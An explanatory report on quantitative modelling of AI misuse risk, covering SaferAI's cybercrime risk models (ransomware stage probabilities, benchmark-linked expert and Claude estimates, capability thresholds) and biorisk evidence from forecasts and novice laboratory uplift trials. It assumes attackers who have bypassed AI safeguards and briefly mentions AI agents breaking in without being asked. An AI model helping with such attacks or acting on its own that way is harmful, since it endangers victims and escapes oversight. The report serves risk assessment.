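Cybercrime is easier to estimate step by step than epidemics or core melts, because it happens every day. Police, security companies and victims publish some of what they see, and most of the damage can be measured in money. SaferAI, a non-profit in Paris, therefore chose cybercrime as the first test of its method for estimating AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine risk models, each covering one type of attack.

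All nine use the same formula:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Murray and colleagues estimated these four quantities first assuming AI gives attackers no help, and again assuming attackers have AI of a given ability. They call the results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. For now, the model's structure is more useful than its totals because critics can see which estimate to dispute.

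### Choosing the scenarios

A scenario specifies an attacker, a target and a kind of attack. For attackers, the team used a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5). For targets, it grouped the industries on American and British government lists of critical infrastructure. There were far too many possible combinations to model in detail, so the team kept those that were common in the historical record, realistic, likely to get noticeably worse with AI, and different enough from one another. The nine chosen scenarios range from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payment to a state unit that steals missile designs.

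### Ransomware against small companies

The scenario with the most detailed published workings concerns ransomware, malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment to unlock them. The attackers are groups of about ten people with roughly $1 million in funding. They target companies with 75 to 250 employees. They get the software from a larger criminal business, copy a company's data before encrypting it, and threaten to publish the copy.

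Nobody keeps a register of such groups, so Murray and colleagues started from the number of ransomware affiliates, the criminals who carry out the attacks. They assumed that the main ransomware businesses had 700 affiliates, partly because one business, LockBit, once had 193. They assumed that about 200 of these were ten-person groups, that 40% of the groups target companies of this size, that 40% of those use both encryption and stolen data, and that 29% of the remaining groups break in by the route in the scenario. That leaves about ten groups, with a range of 1 to 40 (5th to 95th percentile).

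The share of groups using both encryption and stolen data came from the source with the most directly usable figure. Other sources reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though some of those cases may not have involved encryption. A share of 83% would give about 19 groups.

The team had three estimates of how many attempts a group makes per year. Working hours suggested a maximum of about 150. Dividing known successes per criminal by an assumed 10% chance of technical success suggested 350. A group that needs one paid ransom a month to keep going would have to make 400 attempts, if 10% succeed technically and 30% of those victims pay. The team settled on 200, with a range of 75 to 500.

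Each attempt then has to pass through a series of stages, which the team took from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 kinds by purpose. The team left out any stage that other stages already covered or whose failure would not stop the attack. Each percentage below is the chance that attackers who reach a stage will succeed at it.

| Stage | Most likely value | Range |
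|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 100% | none |
| Getting into the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding the important systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping contact with the software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
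| Encrypting files | 80% | 60–90% |
| Getting paid | 30% | 15–50% |

Multiplying the most likely values as far as encryption gives 6.4%, and including payment gives 1.92%. So the yearly number of paid ransoms is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.0192 ≈ 38.

The groups hope for an average ransom of around $100,000, or about $3.8 million a year in total. This excludes the cost of restoring systems, which the experts estimated separately and which victims bear even if they refuse to pay the ransom.

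This calculation is simpler than the paper's, which uses the whole ranges, but it shows that at least one of the inputs is probably wrong. Each group collects fewer than four ransoms a year, or about $380,000 shared among ten people. Yet the team assumed that a group wants about twelve, and it cites running costs of at least $100,000 a month for some ransomware gangs. At the 6.4% technical success rate that the stages imply, a group would need over 600 attempts to collect twelve ransoms.

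The size of the ransom is also uncertain. Murray and colleagues cite an average payment of $330,000 for companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million in 2024, but also averages for LockBit's affiliates of about $30,000 in 2024 and $5,000 in 2025. With 38 payments, the yearly total could range from $0.2 million to $13 million depending on which average applies.

### From benchmark scores to criminal success

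To include AI's abilities in the calculation, the team chose two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, whose results developers already report. Cybench uses exercises from security competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Each quantity in a scenario depends on the AI's score on one of these benchmarks.

Experts cannot give a separate estimate for every possible score, so the researchers ordered the tasks by difficulty. They described an AI model's level by the hardest task it can complete, assuming it can also complete all the easier ones. They ordered the Cybench tasks by how long the fastest human team took on each. BountyBench has no such record, so they had language models rank its tasks in four ways and then merged the rankings.

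Real AI models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best performer on BountyBench that the team knew of, OpenAI's Codex running the o3-high model, found the flaw in five of the 47 tasks. Ranked from easiest to hardest, these were the 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. The team added these ranks to get 113. It then summed the ranks from 1 upward, stopping before the total passed 113. Since 1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105 and adding 15 would give 120, Codex counted as reaching task 14. The estimates for that level are for an AI that can do only the 14 easiest tasks, whereas Codex did two of those and three much harder ones. It is unclear which would help a criminal more.

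Neither benchmark tests deception or negotiation, which several scenarios depend on. The team assumed that technical ability gives some indication of these skills. Some participants in its expert workshop doubted this, because recent training has made AI models much better at technical work without improving their writing as much.

### Estimates from people and from a language model

There are no data linking a benchmark task to a criminal's chance of success, so the link has to be judged by experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43 security specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They followed the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Each expert first studied the questions and answered alone, giving a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. Experienced forecasters then led an online discussion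 of the experts' differences. Afterwards each expert revised their answers alone, without having to reach a consensus, and the analysts combined them.

Each expert had to give 50 sets of answers for the ransomware scenario alone, covering ten quantities at five levels of AI. The team limited the number of quantities to ten by skipping the stages that already succeed at least 85% of the time.

Much of the discussion was about what holds criminals back. Some experts thought AI would bring new groups into ransomware by supplying skills they lack. Others replied that the main barrier is getting accepted as an affiliate by a group such as LockBit, which asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Experts were also split over whether AI would make victims more likely to pay. A capable AI might find more damaging data to threaten a victim with, but many companies have a fixed policy on paying, and the police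 have professional negotiators.

The experts varied in how careful they were. One gave a figure that was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently having ignored that baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI. The team also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as people who know they are outliers arguably should. The correlation between an expert's distance from the average and the width of their range varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Even a high correlation wouldn't show that an expert was right, since all nine could be wrong.

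Covering all nine scenarios in this way would have taken thousands of estimates. For the other eight, the team instructed a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different security specialists. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

Both the human experts and Claude made estimates for the ransomware scenario. Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the size of the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences compound because the estimates are multiplied together. For example, halving the figures for attackers, attempts and damage reduces the estimated harm to an eighth. The experts estimated a much larger increase in total harm than Claude did, in places more than ten times as large.

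Claude played all five expert roles, so their estimates were not independent. They varied less than the human estimates, perhaps because they shared the same assumptions. Claude also sometimes gave a lower risk for a harder task, which is inconsistent if an AI that can do the harder task can also do the easier ones. Claude and the human panel agreed on the probabilities in one ransomware scenario, but that is weak evidence for using Claude's estimates of espionage or attacks on power grids, where the team had no human panel for comparison.

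### Combining the estimates

The team combined the estimates in a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each quantity has a probability distribution and arrows show which quantities depend on which. Arrows run from the benchmark level to the attackers, attempts, stages and damage, and from those to the total harm. When someone sets the benchmark level, the network uses the experts' estimates for that level.

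Each expert's answers have to become a curve. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the team used the PERT distribution, which has a minimum *a*, a most likely value *m* and a maximum *b*, and whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6.

The baseline estimate for the number of ransomware groups has a most likely value of 10 and a range of 1 to 40, which is close to a PERT distribution from 0 to 70. The mean of that distribution is (0 + 4 × 10 + 70) / 6, or about 18. This is almost twice the most likely value because the range extends much further above 10 than below it.

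Combining the ends of the ranges gives a result too wide to be useful. With every quantity in the ransomware scenario at its 5th percentile, the criminals would collect one ransom in about 80 years, and with every quantity at its 95th, they would collect over 4,000 a year. It is very unlikely that all the quantities would be extreme in the same direction. *Monte Carlo simulation* accounts for this. A computer draws a random value for each quantity from its distribution, multiplies the values, records the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. Three such draws, with invented values, might look like this.

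| Groups | Attempts each | Chance of a paid ransom | Ransom | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 1% | $80,000 | $0.6 million |
| 12 | 220 | 2% | $100,000 | $5.3 million |
| 35 | 400 | 4% | $150,000 | $84 million |

The average is about $30 million, although two of the three totals are far below it. In the real simulation, each draw takes all its values from one randomly chosen expert. An expert who expects many attackers may also expect high damage. Mixing experts within a draw would average out the differences between experts and make the result look more certain than it is.

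We can illustrate AI's effect on the overall chance of a paid ransom by applying invented increases to the most likely values. Suppose AI raises the chance of getting into the network from 60% to 75% and the chance of running malicious code from 50% to 60%. The overall chance then rises by half.

| | Without AI | With AI | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 19% |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 260 | 28% |
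| Chance of a paid ransom | 1.92% | 2.88% | 43% |
| Ransom | $100,000 | $110,000 | 10% |
| Yearly total | $3.8 million | $9.9 million | |

None of the estimates that AI changed rose by more than 30%, but the total is 2.6 times as high. The last column shows how much of that increase comes from each quantity. Since the quantities are multiplied together, each one's share is the logarithm of the factor by which it rose, divided by the logarithm of the factor by which the total rose. Murray and colleagues used the same calculation, a form of the Shapley value from economics, to find which quantities contribute most to the risk in each scenario.

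### Results across the nine scenarios

The main results compare the baseline with a scenario in which attackers use the best AI of October 2025 and have bypassed all its safeguards.

| Scenario | Attacker | Expected harm with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud by email | Lone amateur | Higher (largest rise) |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three criminals | Higher |
| Stealing and selling passwords | One to three criminals | Higher |
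| Flooding a company's servers | Ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware, small company | Ten professionals | Higher |
| Ransomware, large company | Ten professionals | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power company | Leading cyber agency | Higher |
| Sabotage of a multi-state power company | Leading cyber agency | Higher |
| Espionage against an arms maker | Top state unit | Lower |

The two falls in estimated harm are odd. Claude explained them by saying that AI of that time would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause, which is that Claude's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 0 to 70 with a most likely value of 10, and Claude's estimate with AI runs from 5 to 20 with a most likely value of 12. The most likely value rises, but the mean drops from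 18 to 12. Here AI appears to reduce the harm only because the estimator left out the upper end of the range. The same effect must also lower the totals in at least some of the scenarios where harm rose.

The estimates were significantly higher again for an AI that has mastered both benchmarks. For the multi-state power company, Claude's stated reason was that sophisticated break-ins were a bottleneck that AI of 2025 could not help much with, but an AI that could solve the hardest test tasks probably could.

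In some scenarios, risk rose mostly because AI brought in more attackers, and in others mostly because it raised their success rate or the damage they caused. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest driver, and Claude's reasons included the greater risk of getting caught when making more attempts. The increase in risk did not depend consistently on the attackers' skill. Given where the estimates came from, this is only weak evidence against the common assumption that AI mainly helps novices.

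The team modelled small and large targets separately to see whether AI lets criminals move to bigger victims. It found no clear sign of this for ransomware. The evidence for power companies was mixed, because more attackers went after the large ones but successful attacks on them increased less than those on small ones.

The ranges were wide and mostly grew wider as the AI improved. In the ransomware scenario, more than three quarters of the outcomes simulated from the human experts' estimates fell below the average total harm with AI, because a small number of very harmful outcomes accounted for much of that average. All four quantities contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on just one of them, such as the number of criminal groups, would not reduce it much.

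### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

A developer with a risk limit needs to run this calculation in reverse, to find the level of ability at which the harm reaches the limit. An earlier SaferAI essay, *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, proposed doing this. It argues that a company that sets a capability threshold has chosen an acceptable level of risk, even if it doesn't realise it. In the essay's example, two people disagree about whether some safeguards are strong enough. One thinks a disaster with over a million deaths is quite likely despite them, while the other puts the chance at about 5% and considers that acceptable. They disagree about both the odds and how much risk to tolerate, and no test of the AI model can settle the second question. Like Koessler and colleagues, the essay proposes that a company set its risk limit first and derive the capability threshold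 from it, but it would use the same calculation to set the safeguards too.

The developer would run a simulation like the ransomware model at each level of AI capability and look for the crossing point. The figures here are invented.

| Level of AI | Expected yearly harm | Chance that the true average exceeds $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | 1% |
| 2 | $5 million | 2% |
| 3 | $8 million | 6% |
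| 4 | $15 million | 18% |
| 5 | $40 million | 45% |

The threshold is level 4 if the limit is an expected harm of $10 million, and level 3 if the limit is a 5% chance that the true average exceeds $20 million. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives a similar example, in which one is 90% confident that an AI with a certain score means over $1 billion of expected damage a year.

The last column shows how unsure the experts are about the average year. It doesn't show how much worse than average a single year could be. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that rare, enormous losses probably account for much of the damage from some attacks. They suggest estimating these losses separately because experts find them hard to include in an average.

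The table also shows the total harm when all the attackers in the scenario use AI of that level. The harm added by one release depends on which models attackers already have. If level 3 models are freely available, a level 4 release adds $7 million a year. A developer with a limit of $2 million on added harm would then need safeguards that prevent about 70% of the increase. SaferAI's published risk models leave out safeguards because determined attackers could still get around them. Murray and colleagues say it would be simple to add a factor for the chance that an attacker gets access.

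Two features of the ransomware model make a single threshold harder to find. The model uses two benchmarks, so different combinations of scores could bring the harm to the limit. With Claude's estimates, which sometimes fall as the tasks get harder, the harm could also cross the limit, drop back below it and cross it again as scores rise.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two leading proposals. SaferAI's approach estimates risk from scenarios, while the other uses a Bayesian network to set thresholds. In practice, the first produces a figure for harm, which somebody then has to compare with a limit, and the second produces a rule that testers can apply.

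SaferAI's models already contain Bayesian networks, but the team designed them to calculate the chance that a whole attack succeeds. The networks don't include enough information about how the stages of an attack affect one another to answer most other questions. They are sufficient for finding a threshold, because that only requires running the simulation forwards at every level. Inferring from a year of heavy losses what kind of AI the criminals probably had would require more information about the stages, as well as about how many criminals use each AI model.

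Jackson and colleagues, some of whom also worked on SaferAI's models, list validation and the use of evidence among the open questions, along with the structure, scope and governance of risk models. A capability threshold such as OpenAI's for cyberattacks would be easier to challenge if the company published even a rough calculation like this with it.

### Scenarios the nine models leave out

The rules for choosing scenarios favoured attacks that have happened before. The team excluded amateurs attacking critical infrastructure, for example, because amateurs generally can't do it. But an AI that made it possible is the kind a developer should worry about. The formula also works poorly for such cases, because if there are no such attackers today, the baseline is zero, and any percentage increase on zero is still zero. Somebody would have to guess the number of new attackers instead. Murray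 and colleagues accept this, and say that entirely new kinds of attack would need a different method.

In all nine scenarios, a person or an organisation decides to attack. The totals therefore exclude break-ins that an AI agent carries out without being asked, though the SaferAI team hopes to apply its method to loss of control later.

The scenarios are also narrow. The ransomware scenario covers about ten of the 200 groups of that type that the team assumed to exist. A developer deciding on a release wants to know the effect on cybercrime as a whole, but adding the nine totals wouldn't give that and could count some losses twice. In the password scenario, most of the harm occurs when other criminals buy and use the passwords, and another scenario might already include those buyers.

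### Stages that depend on each other

Multiplying the success rates for each stage gives the correct overall probability only if each rate is measured among attackers who passed the earlier stages. Suppose half of all companies have weak defences, where attackers succeed at each stage 90% of the time, and half have strong ones, where they succeed 30% of the time. The average for any stage is 60%, and multiplying three of those gives 21.6%. The true chance of passing all three is the average of 0.9³ and 0.3³, which is 37.8%. Attackers who pass the first stage are mostly inside companies with weak defences, so the correct rates for the three stages are 60%, 75% and 84%.

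Murray and colleagues rightly asked their experts for each stage's chance of success given that the previous stage had succeeded. Experts may struggle to answer this, especially when an attacker may have to repeat a stage several times and the expert has to give one percentage for all the repetitions. An expert who forgets to assume that the earlier stages succeeded would make attacks look less likely to succeed than they are.

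The models also count an attack as a failure if any stage fails, but in practice criminals adapt. The ransomware group Cl0p used to both encrypt files and steal data, and now often only steals data. The ransomware model counts an attack without encryption as a failure, even when the victim pays.

### Benchmarks that run out

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024. In late 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks its developer ran. A model that solves all the Cybench tasks receives the highest risk estimate the experts gave, and so does any stronger model. For BountyBench, the team had to use scores that were already out of date when it ran its simulations, and it thinks this led it to underestimate the risk.

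The remedy is a harder benchmark, but the existing estimates wouldn't apply to it. Experts would have to judge what each new task implies for each quantity, and the human panel took weeks or months to work through one scenario. The time required is the best argument for using language models as estimators, despite their faults. A developer could also ask the human experts about described abilities, such as completing a whole intrusion in a test network without help. These descriptions don't go out of date when a particular set of tasks does, but testers would have to decide whether an AI model fits them, so the estimate would be less precise than one based on a score.

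### Defenders with AI

Murray and colleagues estimate the harm with AI by assuming that only attackers have improved. They left out better defences because they expect that attackers are likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. This is plausible for small companies. The paper cites British government findings that a tenth of devices may still lack a security update four months after its release.

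But leaving out defenders' use of AI could have a large effect on the estimate. In the example with invented increases, AI raised the chance of getting into a network from 60% to 75%. If defenders used the same AI to find and fix flaws, and this cut the chance to 50%, yearly ransoms would be $6.6 million instead of $9.9 million. A little under half of the increase would remain, and a release that had seemed to exceed a limit might meet it. BountyBench also tests whether AI models can repair the flaws, so some evidence about defenders' use of AI already exists. The experts would have to estimate how soon small companies would use AI for this.

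Defenders also complicate the most obvious test of the method, which is to compare its predictions with recorded losses. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that if a risk model predicts ten times the damage and recorded losses don't change, its makers can go back and look for the mistake. They might not find one, because losses could also stay level if defenders improved as much as attackers did, or if the police broke up a major gang, as they did with LockBit in February 2024.

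## Biological risk: expert forecasts and laboratory trials

A risk model for cybercrime can start from data on victims and payments, but no such data exist for epidemics started with AI's help. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes successful biological attacks as exceedingly rare, and nobody has yet carried one out with AI. Researchers have used two substitutes for these data. Some have asked specialists how likely such an epidemic is, which gives a figure for the harm itself, but nobody can check it. Others have measured in a laboratory how much AI models help beginners. Anyone with the money can repeat that measurement, but it covers only one step on the way to an epidemic.

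### Asking the specialists

The main forecasting study is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 paper *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. The institute questioned 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. Most of the specialists had doctorates, and 27 claimed expertise in both laboratory biology and biosecurity. Everyone estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, then estimated it again assuming that AI had reached a particular ability or that certain safeguards were in place.

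| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI and on DNA orders | 0.4% |

The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI's abilities.

The safeguards in the last row come from two industries. AI companies keep their models' files private and stop users from getting around refusals, and the law requires sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together these safeguards remove 0.85 of the 0.95 percentage points that the AI ability adds, or about nine tenths. A developer can't claim all of that reduction for its own release because it doesn't control the DNA sellers. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* lists a report in *Science* that the US has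 imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, but the panel assumed mandatory screening across the major economies.

A median also doesn't show how far apart the forecasts are. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey of 77 people by the same institute. The survey covered a slightly broader event, 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, and counted laboratory leaks as well as attacks. The median forecast was again 0.3% a year, but a quarter of the group answered 0.005% or less (at most once in 20,000 years) and another quarter answered 1% or more (at least once a century).

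### Test scores that arrived early

The 2025 panel underestimated AI's progress on the Virology Capabilities Test, the test in the table. The test has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. According to the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent thought AI would not match the top team until after 2030. The institute then checked with the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and found that OpenAI's o3 model had already matched the top team by April 2025. TIME's *AI Bests Virus Experts, Raising Biohazard Fears* gives o3's score as 43.8%, against an average of 22.1% for virologists with PhDs answering in their own specialities. A year later, Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* put the latest models at 55% to 61%.

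It is tempting to conclude that the panel's epidemic forecast is too low as well. By the panel's own figures it is. Take an expert who gave both median answers, and call the probability they assigned to AI having this ability by early 2026 *p*, and the risk without it *r*. To be consistent, they needed

0.3% = p × 1.5% + (1 − p) × r.

Even if *r* were zero, *p* could be no more than 20%. So this expert thought the ability unlikely, and should have changed their forecast to 1.5% on learning that it already existed.

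But experts who didn't expect AI to beat the best virologists until the 2030s may have pictured an AI that was also far more advanced in every other way. The 1.5% would then be a forecast for that world, whereas o3 did well on written questions. The later survey fits this reading, because the institute ran it after o3 had passed the test and the median forecast was still 0.3%. However, that survey used a different panel, and some of its members may not have known about o3.

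Waiting until 2028 won't settle which figure is better. The chance of a year without such an epidemic is 99.7% if the annual risk is 0.3%, and 98.5% if it is 1.5%. Each year without one therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the lower figure by 0.997/0.985, or about 1.012. Multiplying those odds by 20 would take around 250 years without an epidemic.

### Testing beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether high scores like o3's translate into practical help. The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading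 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their work didn't know which group it came from.

The researchers registered their main measure before the trial began. It was the share of people who completed three core tasks, which together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

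| | With AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Median forecast of the 77 forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Result | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |

After underestimating the AI models, forecasters overestimated the beginners using them. The virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 40% and 30%, and the superforecasters were the most accurate, with 16% and 8%. Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small and the differences between them noisy. The 15 forecasters who were most accurate about the trial had given a median epidemic risk of 0.18%, only slightly below the 0.3% median for everyone.

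After seeing the result, 65 of the 77 answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the epidemic risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. That is a small change for people who had been wrong by a factor of five about the AI group, but it may be reasonable because the epidemic risk also includes leaks and attacks by experts, and a trial of beginners provides little evidence about either.

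### What the null result leaves open

The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. That range includes both no effect (a ratio of 1) and a doubling of a beginner's chance of success (a ratio of 2).

The interval is this wide because so few people succeeded. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants can swing such a result. With two more successes in the AI group, the ratio would have been 1.18, and the trial might have been reported as showing that AI helps slightly.

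The researchers had planned for about 75 people in each group because they expected far more of them to finish. At the success rates they actually saw, Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. A standard formula shows how many people a better trial would need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ with a one-sided 5% test, each group needs about

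n = 6.2 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%, that is 250 in each group, more than three times as many as took part.

Hong and colleagues combined all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. It estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which fits the published figures, the probability that AI at least doubles success is about one in seven. People could therefore cite the same estimate to argue either that AI probably helps or that its benefit is unproven.

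Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that the success rates were low, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered. The model's estimate for the core sequence was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.42 would give nearly 3, so it is not a valid way to find the effect over three tasks.

The participants' partial progress also suggests that AI helped somewhat. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at the core task that most people completed, compared with 55.3% of the others. An attacker with more than eight weeks might turn a lead like that into a finished product, or get stuck at the same late step as the students.

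### Written tests and physical work

Trials on paper or on a computer have sometimes found much larger effects. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the published trials, including several covered here.

| Trial | Participants | Type of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-team exercise, 2024 | 15 teams | Planning | No significant uplift |
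| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory | No evidence of uplift |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | 4.16 times the accuracy |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | 153 novices | Laboratory | No significant uplift |

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, interprets the contrast between the last two rows as a sign that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. That is plausible, but manual skill doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. An analysis of the laboratory trial's transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, listed by Homeland Security Newswire, found that the models often gave wrong advice. Beginners may not notice these errors. They also seem to do worse with a model than the model does alone. Hindustan Times reports that novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, compared with 43.8% for o3 alone.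 In the laboratory trial, the researchers checked one task for a link between AI use and performance, and people who used AI more did no better. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

These weaknesses could shrink as models improve and people get used to them, so models from late 2026 may help more than the mid-2025 models in the trial did. No laboratory trial of similar size has yet tested the newer models. Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of the AI group to complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The forecasters overestimated the result of the first trial and may now be underestimating the results of later ones.

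The newer trials that developers run are far smaller. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 20 novices, which compared an early version of Beam with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. The participants wrote plans and did no laboratory work. The difference was not statistically significant, and one result was a marked outlier. The report still concludes that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors". This doesn't follow, because the difference between the models could be zero even if both helped a great deal. Such a trial can help estimate the marginal risk over Kimi K3, but with 20 people it would detect only a very large difference.

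### From uplift to deaths

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a sceptical review from 2024, argues that a claim that AI raises biological risk needs both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust test. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives such an account for one scenario, in which one to five people make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

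Righetti's model has six quantities: the number of people of each type (biologists with PhDs, science graduates, others), what share of them could make the virus, how many would be caught or stopped, how many would try in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He estimated these from past cases, interviews and forecasts. The right-hand column below assumes that AI enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and helps with planning the attack.

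| | Without this AI | With it |
|---|---|---|
| People who could do it | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Share of them who try each year | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 19 million |
| Chance that an attack becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Deaths if one occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(The share who try is worked backwards from Righetti's other figures. His totals come from a simulation over whole ranges, so the rows don't multiply exactly.)

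The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the newly capable people are not specialists, and Righetti thinks they are less likely to try than biologists with PhDs. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower estimates, in which the yearly chance rises from 0.1% to 0.6%.

Hong and colleagues' result is more informative about this scenario than the wide interval around the ratio suggests. The scenario needs a gain of 10 percentage points. In the trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from about −10 to +7 points. AI may have doubled a small chance of success, but it probably didn't add 10 points for these tasks, with these models, in eight weeks. A real attacker could take longer, but would also have to do more than the participants did, since the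 researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and kept the tasks separate.

A smaller uplift still adds some risk. Suppose the yearly chance of an epidemic rises in proportion to the number of capable people, and that the per-task figure of 1.42 applies to all of them. Righetti's 0.15% then becomes 0.21%, an increase of 0.06 percentage points. Across the interval, from 0.74 to 2.62, the change ranges from a fall of 0.04 points to a rise of 0.24. The limit for the hypothetical release was a rise of 0.01 points, which is inside that range, so the developer couldn't decide from the trial whether to go ahead.

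A perfect trial might not help much either, because the risk without this AI is much more uncertain than the uplift. Righetti's 90% range for that risk runs from 0.02% to 1.4% a year, a factor of 70, while the range for the uplift covers a factor of only about 3.5. Even if the uplift were known to be exactly 1.42, it would add 0.008 percentage points to the annual risk at the bottom of Righetti's range, which is within the limit, and 0.6 points at the top, which is about 60 times the limit.

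Much of that uncertainty is about who would attempt an attack, which no laboratory can measure. David Manheim, who runs a resilience research group, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and the few who do rarely have the skills. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that many people would carry out attacks if they had the skills. Either view would explain an absence of attacks today, but if AI removes the need for skill, we should expect more attacks if Amodei is right than if Manheim is.

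The experts Righetti interviewed said that no single technical step blocks every attack, and compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese. If AI helps an attacker through two barriers, the effects multiply. A trial that tests only laboratory skill would miss other kinds of help, such as help with avoiding the police. Righetti estimates that a successful attack would kill between 100,000 and 10 million people, which adds further uncertainty about the risk.

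Parry and colleagues' forecasters skipped all these steps and estimated the epidemic risk they would expect after various results from a future trial. Their median forecast was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie close to a straight line that starts at about 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each additional 1% of beginners who succeed. The forecasters therefore seem to treat most of today's risk as unrelated to beginners, and a fivefold uplift only about doubles the total. A developer could use that line to set a capability threshold, although the same forecasters had badly misjudged the first trial.

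The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running, according to a co-author writing for the research organisation METR (2026). Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, which is too little time for a trial this long. The co-author therefore proposes a large trial about every six months, with quicker tests for each model in between. If a large trial gave a bad result, a company could strengthen the safeguards on a model it had already released, provided that it had kept the model's files private.

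## From test results to a company's total risk

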